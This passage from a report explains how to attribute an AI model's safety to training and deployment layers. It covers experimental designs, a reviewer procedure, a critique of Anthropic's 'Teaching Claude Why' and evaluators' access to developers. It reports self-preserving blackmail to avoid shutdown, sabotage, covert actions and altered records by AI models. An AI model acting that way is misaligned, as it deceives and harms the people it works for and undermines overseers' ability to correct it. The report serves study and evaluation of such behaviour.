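The total is 14 runs. The two pretraining runs account for most of the cost, at roughly $35,000 each even for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The tester can also run the classifier on saved answers, as in the paired tests described earlier, so the 32 configurations need only 16 sets of answers.

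One person can afford to test the deployment settings. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) tested 48 combinations of safety instructions and content filters on a single rented GPU. Without instructions or filters, 48% of the requests for malicious software succeeded, and a strict filter alone lowered this to 38%. The paper tested each combination on only 50 prompts from each dataset, so the drop amounts to five prompts. When tests cost this little, it is usually worth using more prompts.

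With all 32 results, the developer can calculate any removal effect, any interaction and all five Shapley values. The developer can measure each layer's effect in 16 settings, one for each on/off combination of the other four layers. The layer's Shapley value is a weighted average of those 16 effects. It gives one-fifth of the weight to the layer's effect alone and one-fifth to its effect in the full stack, and splits the remaining three-fifths among the 14 settings in between.

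*AME* (2026), a proposal for dividing credit among contributors to generative AI, tries to avoid most of the training by using LoRA modules, small sets of extra parameters that developers can train separately and then add together. Five modules would take five training runs instead of one for each of the 32 combinations. This assumes that a module learns much the same thing whatever training came before it. In the cheese experiment, two models learned different values from identical fine-tuning because they had earlier been trained on different documents, so the shortcut could fail when layers interact.

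### Why testing half the configurations saves so little

Engineers often run only some of the configurations in a crossed design, which is called a fractional factorial design. Here the five layers are A (data filtering), B (SFT), C (preference optimization), D (system prompt) and E (output classifier), each coded +1 when on and −1 when off. A common choice is to test only the 16 configurations whose five values multiply to +1. Statisticians write this rule as I = ABCDE, where I stands for +1.

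This choice causes aliasing, which means that one estimate combines two effects that the chosen configurations can't separate. Since any label multiplied by itself is +1, multiplying both sides of the rule by A gives A = BCDE. The estimate for data filtering therefore includes the interaction of the other four layers. Similarly, AB = CDE, so the estimate for the interaction between filtering and SFT includes the interaction of the other three layers. Aliasing does little harm if interactions among three or more layers are small.

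*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used this design to test five changes to the architecture and training of small language models, none of them a safety layer. Sengupta trained 16 combinations twice each and measured how badly the models predicted new text, so lower scores are better. The large gains mostly added up. An extra gate in the attention layers lowered the score by 0.019 when it was the only change, but made almost no difference on average across the 16 combinations (an increase of 0.0018). Tested alone, the gate would have looked about as useful as extra normalisation, which lowered the score by 0.019 on average.

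The half design saved Sengupta half of the training because every combination needed its own model. It saves no training in a safety stack, because all eight trained models still appear in the design, each under two deployment settings instead of four. For example, the model with all three training layers is tested once with the prompt and classifier both on and once with both off.

One of those two settings uses the system prompt and the other doesn't, and the same is true for every other model, so the tester still has to generate all 16 sets of answers. If the classifier can run on saved answers, the half design saves only 8 of the classifier's 16 passes over them.

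It also leaves out the configurations that developers usually care about most. The 16 that remain have one, three or five layers on. Removing one layer from the full stack leaves four, so the design can't measure any removal effect directly. It can't measure the added-alone effects directly either, because it has no configuration with all the layers off. Sengupta likewise points out that the gate's average of nearly zero does not show that removing it from the best model would help, because nobody trained that model without it.

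### Halving the preference runs

A developer could save some training by setting C with the rule C = AB. Preference optimization then favours safer responses only if filtering and the safety SFT are both on or both off. This leaves four finished models, one with all three training layers and three with a single layer each. The experiment needs four preference runs instead of eight, but still needs two pretraining runs and four SFT runs.

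ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* gives the calculation for such a design. If a, b and c are the results with one layer each and abc is the result with all three, then

A + BC = ½(a − b − c + abc).

The experiment can estimate only the sum of A's effect and the interaction between B and C. The same applies to the other two layers, so each training layer's effect is confounded with the interaction between the other two.

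The error can be large. Take the results from Li and colleagues' experiment, let B be midtraining and C fine-tuning, and imagine a third layer, A, that does nothing at all. The reductions in misalignment would be 0 points with A alone, 15 with midtraining alone, 20 with fine-tuning alone and 63 with all three. The formula then credits the useless layer with

½(0 − 15 − 20 + 63) = 14 points.

Overlapping layers would cause the opposite error. Given the results of Weng and colleagues' image jailbreak study, a third layer that did nothing would seem to make the model 14.5 points less safe. These studies show that training stages often overlap or depend on each other, so using C = AB to save four of the cheaper runs is risky.

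A statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, suggests running the other half of the design when the first half leaves an important interaction unclear. In a safety stack, the other half is C = −AB, which takes four more preference runs from the same four SFT checkpoints. A developer who has kept those checkpoints can complete the full design and still use all the earlier runs.

If money is short, holding one layer fixed is often safer than testing only half the combinations of layers. A developer who keeps the data filter on throughout needs one pretraining run, two SFT runs and four preference runs to cross the other four layers completely. The results apply only to models trained on filtered data, but those are presumably the models the developer intends to release.

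### Training runs as the unit of replication

Some experimental settings are much harder to change than others. *Split-Plot Designs* (Jones and Nachtsheim, 2009) describes a food company that wanted a better cake mix. Changing the amount of flour or shortening meant making a new batch, and each batch filled many packages. Baking a hundred packages from one batch would reveal a lot about that batch but little about how much batches of the same recipe differ.

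If two models differ in one training layer, such as preference optimization, the gap between their scores includes both the effect of that layer and chance differences between the two training runs, such as the random order of the data. Asking each model more questions measures the gap more precisely but can't separate the two.

Suppose each version of a model has r training runs, and each run answers m prompts. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and between prompts with a standard deviation of τ, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about

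√[2(σ²/r + τ²/(rm))].

This treats the prompts as separate samples for each model, so using the same prompts for both would reduce the second term somewhat. If σ is 3 percentage points, the guess used in the previous section, and the model misbehaves on about 20% of prompts, then τ is 40 points. With one run of each version and 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 4.6 points. Using 10,000 prompts lowers it only to 4.3, while three runs of each version with 1,000 prompts per run lower it to 2.7.

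The effects of the system prompt and classifier are easier to measure because a tester can switch them on and off within one trained model, so anything unusual about its training affects the results both with and without them. A split-plot analysis separates these comparisons within a model from comparisons between models. The name comes from farm experiments in which a treatment such as irrigation covered a whole plot while other treatments varied within it. The analysis tests the effects of training layers against the variation between training runs. It tests the effects of deployment layers, and their interactions with training layers, against the smaller variation within runs. The developer still needs several models to learn whether a system prompt works equally well on all of them.

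A safety stack has several levels of batches, because each pretrained model leads to two SFT models and each of those to two more. Suppose that every training stage adds its own chance variation of 3 points. Ignoring the noise from prompts, the 14-run design measures the average effects of its training layers with these standard errors:

| Layer | Chance variation that remains | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
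| Pretraining data filtering | From all three stages | 5.6 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | From SFT and preference optimization | 3.7 points |
| Preference optimization | From preference optimization only | 2.1 points |

The most expensive layer gets the least precise estimate, even though all 32 configurations contribute to it. The developer also has too few runs to check the assumption of 3 points. An example in ETH Zurich's *Split-Plot Designs* uses four plots for each of two fertiliser schemes, which leaves 2 × (4 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom, or independent comparisons, for estimating how much plots vary by chance. With one pretraining run for each version of the data, the same formula gives 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 degrees of freedom.

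Without repeated runs, an experimenter can try to estimate the noise from the effects themselves by assuming that most of the true effects are zero. Sengupta tried this first and got a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.020. Repeating the runs showed that it was about 0.0036, nearly six times smaller. The first method had counted many real effects as noise, which made the benefit of the extra normalisation seem too small to distinguish from chance.

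Too little replication can also make chance look like an effect. Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models and calculated the interaction between midtraining and fine-tuning for both values, affordability and America. Seven of the 12 interactions had 95% confidence intervals above zero, but the intervals leave out variation between training runs because each version was trained only once. An interaction combines four versions, so its run-to-run standard deviation is twice that of a single version. If the standard deviation for a single version is 3 points, only two interactions are clearly larger than chance: 20 points for affordability in Mistral Nemo and 16 for America in Llama.

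Li and colleagues' main experiment is stronger in this respect because its error bars come from four training runs. On the same assumption, the 28-point interaction would have a standard error of about 3 points.

### What proxy models can add

A developer is unlikely to pretrain a frontier model several times just to measure one layer. It could instead run the full crossed design on a small proxy model, with repeats, and use the results to choose a few configurations to train at full size. This helps only if the safety layers interact in the small model as they do in the large one.

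Another experiment by Baines and colleagues shows how easily a proxy could mislead. They invented a programming language called Python 4 and trained three models on documents describing its rules. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that used only some of the rules. The table shows how often the models followed the other rules, which had appeared only in midtraining. In one version of the experiment, all three models were trained on the same amount of text about the language, while in the other, larger models were trained on more.

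| Followed rules seen only in midtraining | Same text: before fine-tuning | Same text: after | Text scaled to size: before | Text scaled to size: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 39% | 8% | 48% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49% | 26% | 60% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 41% | 11% | 75% | 50% |

Models without this midtraining almost never followed those rules, so the documents account for nearly all of each figure. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 1,024 fine-tuning examples erased about four-fifths of the effect. The largest model lost a similar share when it was midtrained on the same amount of text, but only a third when it was midtrained on more. A proxy experiment therefore has to scale the data as well as the model. The largest model also comes from a different family, and each result comes from one midtraining run.

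A proxy model can be too small to show a layer's effect. A developer who had used only the 4-billion-parameter model from Baines and colleagues' main experiment would have dropped a layer that worked in the larger models, at least when later training did not contradict it.

Researchers also simplify proxies in ways that change what they measure. OpenAI left safety training out of its study of alignment midtraining, so it measured midtraining without a layer that would normally follow it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the same choice would have shown the 15-point gain from midtraining alone but missed the 43-point gain that midtraining adds when the model is also fine-tuned. OpenAI used different documents, so its model might not have shown this interaction, but checking would require a version with safety training.

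Some researchers can test the combination directly on a production model. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapts Li and colleagues' method to Gemini 3 Flash, midtraining it on documents about the traits Gemini should have and then fine-tuning it on chats that demonstrate them. The team found that the chat fine-tuning instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training examples. When fine-tuning already works this well, midtraining may have less to add, as in Qwen3.

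The safest use of a proxy is to find out which layers interact and how much results vary between runs. If the proxy shows a strong interaction between two layers, the developer should train the missing combinations at full size before estimating how much each layer contributes. If it shows no strong interaction after several repeats, leaving out a combination is a more reasonable risk.

### Randomised switches in production

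Unlike proxies, a deployed product provides requests from people who are not running a test. A developer could randomly assign each user a version of the system prompt and classifier, then compare the outcomes.

*Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) studies this kind of randomisation, mainly for use in biology. The experimenter sets only the probability of each intervention, and chance determines the combinations. In a simulation with eight interventions and 64 samples, switching each one on half the time gave an average squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.14 for a carefully chosen fractional design, so random assignment lost little precision. A product with millions of users would produce every combination of a few interventions many times.

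A developer can't responsibly turn off its weapons classifier for half of its users, however. It could instead leave safeguards off for a small share of traffic on less dangerous subjects. Because the precision depends on the smaller group, an experiment with a safeguard off for 1% of users needs about 25 times as many users as an even split to reach the same precision. The developer could also randomise between the current safeguard and a stricter one, so that nobody gets less protection than before. That measures the effect of the extra strictness but not of the safeguard as a whole.

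Randomisation should be by account, because someone whose request is blocked may reword it and try again. If each message were randomised separately, a persistent attacker would soon get the weaker setting, and the comparison would mix the effects of the two settings.

A developer can include training layers in the experiment only if it has already trained models without them. It could then send some users to a model trained with a given safety stage and others to a model trained without it. A million conversations with each would measure the difference between those two models very precisely, but the comparison would still include only one training run of each kind.

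## Judging a developer's claim that a training method made its model safe

Most reviewers can't run the experiments described so far. They have a developer's article or system card reporting that the company trained its model in a new way and that the model now behaves better. They can still judge the claim by working out which experiment would settle it and how close the published evidence comes to that experiment.

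### A procedure for reviewers

Suppose a developer writes that a new set of fine-tuning examples made its model safe. A reviewer can check the claim in six steps.

1. Restate the claim as a comparison. Here it would be that the released model gives harmful help on fewer of a given set of requests than the same model would have given without the new examples. If the developer hasn't named a behaviour and a test, the reviewer should ask for both.
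2. List everything else that changed. The list should cover the pretraining data, the other training stages, the rewards, the system prompt and the classifiers. It should also cover the test itself, since a new grading rule can raise a score without any change in the model.
3. Find the model without the method. The previous release is a poor substitute, because it usually differs in many other ways. Sometimes the right model doesn't exist, as with the missing version of Gemini that had reinforcement learning but no SFT.
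4. Check that the tested model is the released one. It may be a smaller model, an earlier checkpoint, or the released model without its usual safeguards.
5. Look for held-out tests, and ask whether the developer used their results to choose between versions of the method. A test stops being held out once it has helped to pick the winner.
6. Match the wording to the evidence, using the scale below.

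OpenAI's claim from its scheming study with Apollo Research is fairly easy to judge. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training models to reason about a written anti-scheming policy cut covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The study's main strength is that it compares the trained models with models that didn't receive this training. But the trained models were versions made for the study, and part of the fall may reflect their greater awareness of being tested. A reviewer could accept that the training greatly reduced covert actions in these tests, but not that it made the o3 in ChatGPT honest.

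### A scale of claims

The claims in this table become more specific from top to bottom.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example from the earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used the method | A training record or a clear statement | OpenAI filtered GPT-6 Astra's training text |
| Behaviour improved in the release that included the method | The same test on both releases | Refusals of cyber jailbreaks rose from 59% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% in GPT-6 Astra |
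| The method had an effect in a proxy model | Matched proxy models with and without it | Documents about well-behaved AI lowered misaligned choices in a 6.9-billion-parameter model |
| The training stage that included the method changed this model | Checkpoints from before and after the stage | SFT cut unsafe answers on AILuminate by 30.6 points in OLMo 3 Instruct |
| Removing the method from the released model would change behaviour by this much | The released model with and without the method, and everything else in place | Turning off auto mode raised the success rate of browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 from 0% to 3.70% |

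Evidence that supports one row does not always support the row above it. A method can work in a proxy model but fail to improve the next release, for example because other changes cancel its effect.

The last row is much easier to reach for a safeguard such as auto mode than for a training method, because testing a training method this way requires retraining the model. Retraining OLMo 2 without its suspect preference pairs came close to the last row, but that model had only 7 billion parameters. For frontier models, developers usually publish evidence for the second and third rows and leave readers to infer the last.

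### The claim in *Teaching Claude Why*

In tests in 2025, models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how the company changed its safety training in response.

They considered three possible explanations for the blackmail: the safety training accidentally rewarded it, other training encouraged it, or the safety training left a gap. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests put the model in charge of software tools. In a situation its safety training did not cover, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about AI systems that turn on people. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often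 when the AI in one test had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

In the article, Kutasov and colleagues make claims about experiments on Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 and the base models behind them. They also make claims about a product, writing that their findings shaped most of the changes to Claude's safety training data between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and that these changes produced a far safer model. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests and others like them.

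### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

The main experiments used three honeypots, which are tests that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. In these tests, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned actions after different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
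| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar scenarios, in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| A similar amount, with better-reasoned responses | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens with better-reasoned responses | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users with ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The advice data without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |

The 15% result is surprising because the training scenarios closely resembled the tests, and the model avoided the temptation in every training scenario. To get better-reasoned responses, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They then deleted the instructions and trained on the new responses, which discussed the model's ethical obligations at greater length.

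The amount of data does not seem to explain the difference, since the results were similar when the researchers repeated some measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset. The comparison is therefore good evidence that response quality matters, but weaker evidence for Kutasov and colleagues' interpretation that the reasons matter more than the actions. The two sets of responses differed in what the model did as well as why, because the extra instructions also told it to raise objections and seek human decisions. In one example, the model trained on such instructions would have learned to state its position and use proper channels, while the ordinary response just declined to commit sabotage.

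The 3% figure comes from the best of at least seven sets of instructions, so selection may make it look slightly too good. If seven sets all had a true rate of 5%, and each measurement had a standard error of 1 percentage point, the lowest result would average about 3.6%. That effect is far too small to explain a fall from 15% to 3%.

The advice data are more interesting for a reviewer because they look so different from the test. The user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the honeypots the AI faces the dilemma itself and can act on it. For example, a user who protects a power grid from hackers asks whether automated defences should be able to act more widely without human approval. Claude discusses the risks but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens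 of scenarios resembling the test.

However, the advice was somewhat related to the test. Anthropic's process for writing it started from a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests. The dataset had a new format but a similar subject, so the result shows that the training carried over from talking to acting. It is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had in mind.

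A broader test gives some reassurance on this point. The model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the honeypots lowered the honeypot scores without reducing misbehaviour on the audit. This is a strong argument for the fifth step in the procedure, because a developer who looked only at the honeypots would have rated 85 million tokens of test-like data and 3 million tokens of advice as equally effective.

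Claude rewrote the responses in the advice data after being shown the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for the model. The misalignment rate was 19% when this step was left out. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions gave a rate of 2%, which is within the margin of error of the result with all steps included. Kutasov and colleagues credit the rewriting with a 19-fold reduction, but they measured this by removing the rewriting and keeping the other steps, so it doesn't show what rewriting would achieve without them.

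### Constitution documents and stories

Another set of experiments tested training on documents instead of conversations. The researchers trained a base model on artificial documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. The blackmail rate was 65% without the documents and 19% with them.

These figures are not comparable with the 22% and 3% above because they come from a different starting model and from the blackmail test alone, while the others are averages of three tests. The experiments therefore don't show that the documents did less than the conversations, though putting all the figures on one scale may make it look that way.

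More documents had a larger effect. One collection of more than 300 million tokens lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. Adding about 12,000 stories cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none focused on blackmail.

The comparison model skipped the document stage, as in OpenAI's midtraining study, so extra training on any text might account for part of the improvement. It is unlikely to account for most of it, because the type of document mattered. The researchers found that imitations of blog posts, papers and podcasts worked best, which would be hard to explain if the content made no difference.

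### Four starting models and reinforcement learning

A developer also needs to know whether these gains persist through later training. The researchers prepared four versions of a Haiku-sized model and applied reinforcement learning to each.

| Version | Constitution documents | Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | General chats and agent tasks |
| B | Yes | The same general data |
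| C | Yes | High-quality examples about avoiding harm |
| D | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs |

Kutasov and colleagues report that the advantage of the documents and the better examples lasted through reinforcement learning, and that the documents interacted positively with that training. Testing A and B before and after reinforcement learning gives the four results needed to check for such an interaction. Comparing C or D with B shows what the better examples add to a model already trained on the documents.

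None of the four versions was trained on the better examples without the documents. Such a version might have been as well aligned as C, which would make the documents redundant. It might also have been much less aligned, as in the Qwen2.5 experiment, where midtraining and fine-tuning each depended on the other. Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods "stack on top of each other", but we can't tell from these four versions whether the documents and the better examples do.

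The reinforcement learning was also mild by the standards of a frontier model. It used only tasks aimed at avoiding harm, which Anthropic chose as the most likely to reduce misalignment. A production model also gets much reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and long agent tasks, some of which might reward cheating. The experiment shows that the benefit of the documents persisted through further safety training. Training that conflicts with the documents is a harder test, and in the dispatcher experiment described earlier, 164 conflicting examples undid most of the effect of midtraining.

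The last experiment changed the reinforcement learning itself. The researchers used more varied system prompts and added descriptions of software tools that the model never needed, and the model then improved slightly faster on the honeypots. Because they kept the users' harmful requests the same, this is good evidence that variety in the surrounding material helps.

### From the experiments to Claude Opus 4.5

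These experiments support the third row of the scale well because the methods had large effects in Sonnet 4 and in smaller experimental models. Supporting the claim about Opus 4.5 requires comparing that model with a version trained without these methods. Anthropic has not published results for such a version and probably never trained one.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 differ in much more than these methods. Kutasov and colleagues mention "more prosaic improvements" to the training data, reinforcement learning tasks and rewards over the same period, but do not estimate their effects. Opus 4.5 might also have recognised the tests. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have learned of it in pretraining, but the researchers do not say whether this is also true of Opus 4.5.

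A score of 0% also makes it hard to tell how much each method contributed. In Sonnet 4, the advice data alone lowered the honeypot average to about 1%. If Opus 4.5 is similar, Anthropic could have left out any of its other methods and still measured a rate near zero.

Anthropic's inference is still reasonable, and the timing of the improvement is not the only evidence for it. Several methods worked, in models of two sizes. Larger amounts of data worked better, and removing the most important step from one dataset undid nearly all its benefit. Anthropic then applied the methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements. If the methods did nothing in Opus 4.5, they would have had to stop working just when Anthropic began using them in its products.

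Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was also near zero, but it misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This matches what the experiments predict for a model that learned from test-like scenarios. However, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are different models with different training, so this uncontrolled comparison is only suggestive.

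A safety report could fairly state that Anthropic used these methods in Opus 4.5, that the methods greatly reduced misalignment in experiments on other models, and that they probably contributed to Opus 4.5's better scores by an unknown amount. The evidence does not show that teaching Claude the reasons for good behaviour eliminated blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale, that other companies might get different results, and that they don't fully understand why the documents work better than chats. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also found that models, including Opus 4.5, still answered differently when asked what they think and what Claude thinks, so the training had not fully led the models to identify as the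 character it describes.

They add that a 0% result on the current tests does not guarantee the same result in other situations. Later case studies from Anthropic illustrate this. Outside the original blackmail scenarios, agents in simulated workplaces altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

### A comparison with bank models

Banks have long had to justify the statistical models they use to make loans and measure risk. From 2011, the main US guidance on checking these models was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

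The agencies say validation should assess a model's "conceptual soundness" as well as its accuracy. This includes the assumptions behind the model, the choice of data and the tests carried out during development. Reviewers are supposed to examine the quality and extent of this developmental evidence, and the tests may include results on held-out data and comparisons with other methods or assumptions. A reviewer applying this standard to *Teaching Claude Why* would ask for the missing version of the four-model experiment as well as the final scores.

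Two of the agencies' other recommendations also apply well to safety claims. One is "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. The other is to assess the combined risk of models that share data, methods or assumptions. Several safety layers built on one policy present the same problem.

The comparison is limited because the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and because supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, so the exclusion could change.

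A bank can check its predictions against later outcomes, such as how many borrowers repaid their loans, but an AI developer seldom learns whether a refusal prevented harm, and the worst kinds of misuse are too rare to count. A bank's validator mainly needs to know whether a model is fit for its purpose. That judgment, like OpenAI's release decisions, does not require knowing how much each step in producing the model contributed to the result.

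### What an outside reviewer needs

A reviewer who wants to go beyond published results needs several kinds of internal evidence.

| Evidence | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from before and after each training stage | Measure how each stage changed the model |
| Ablation results, from tests in which the developer left out one part of the training, including unpublished ones | See what each method adds and how many versions the developer tried |
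| A dated change log for data, rewards, graders, prompts and classifiers | List the other possible causes of an improvement |
| Classifier logs, with version numbers and the model's original answers | Separate refusals from blocks |

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models over the internet. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. OpenAI also had to approve the published account. Comparing the two versions could show the combined effect of whatever OpenAI had removed, but not the effect of each part. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint also come too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development.

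In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders access like that of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators get the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work, and that developers explain any refusal. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

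### Access at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement, announced on October 15, comes closer to that standard. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators are starting with more limited arrangements. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, still needs approval to publish.

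Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. If METR's access works as described, its team could ask for the checkpoints and ablations behind *Teaching Claude Why*, and ask engineers what the "prosaic improvements" were.

Reviewers still have no access to customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The first restriction could make classifier logs from real traffic hard to use, because each entry concerns something a customer wrote. Anthropic could instead provide counts or run the classifiers on test requests. Architecture matters less for judging a training method, but a reviewer comparing two releases would want to know whether it changed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic may share such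 details after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

An early review suggests that reviewers with this kind of access can disagree with the developer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review did not examine the effects of particular safety methods, so it is more useful as a sign of reviewers' independence than as an example of how to attribute a model's safety to one method.

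### Access at OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangements, announced on November 16, are narrower but more precisely described. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for each of the four organisations.

Apollo Research has the most useful access for attribution. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, where they will see selected checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results and "training intervention records", which sound close to a change log. One of the claims they will test is that training did not give models an incentive to undermine their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that they can send questions to intermediate checkpoints and see the rewards from reinforcement learning. They could use this access to follow a behaviour through a training run and see when it appeared.

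METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to its checkpoints and monitoring records. This can show how behaviour changed during the run, but not which method caused the change. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. That would help with the fifth step of the procedure, since a training method can look effective because the tests are too narrow. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

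Critics say this falls well short of employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that Apollo can speak freely only with pre-approved staff. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for such assessments exist yet.

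These restrictions matter for attribution because the most important confounder may be a change that nobody thought to record. For example, an engineer might mention in conversation that the team had also replaced the grading model that month. Under Apollo's terms, the assessors could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or they established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, the assessors could at least report that and explain how it limited their conclusions.

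OpenAI can also withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts this with METR's ideal, in which evaluators would have about the same access to training code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

With such access, an evaluator could run a missing comparison instead of just asking for it, though OpenAI's published terms mention computing power for tests but not for training another model. Existing ablations are an easier source of comparisons. Kutasov and colleagues write that when Anthropic suspects that a reinforcement learning environment is causing a problem, it trains with and without that environment. Developers therefore already have some of the comparisons a reviewer needs and could share them with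 little extra work.
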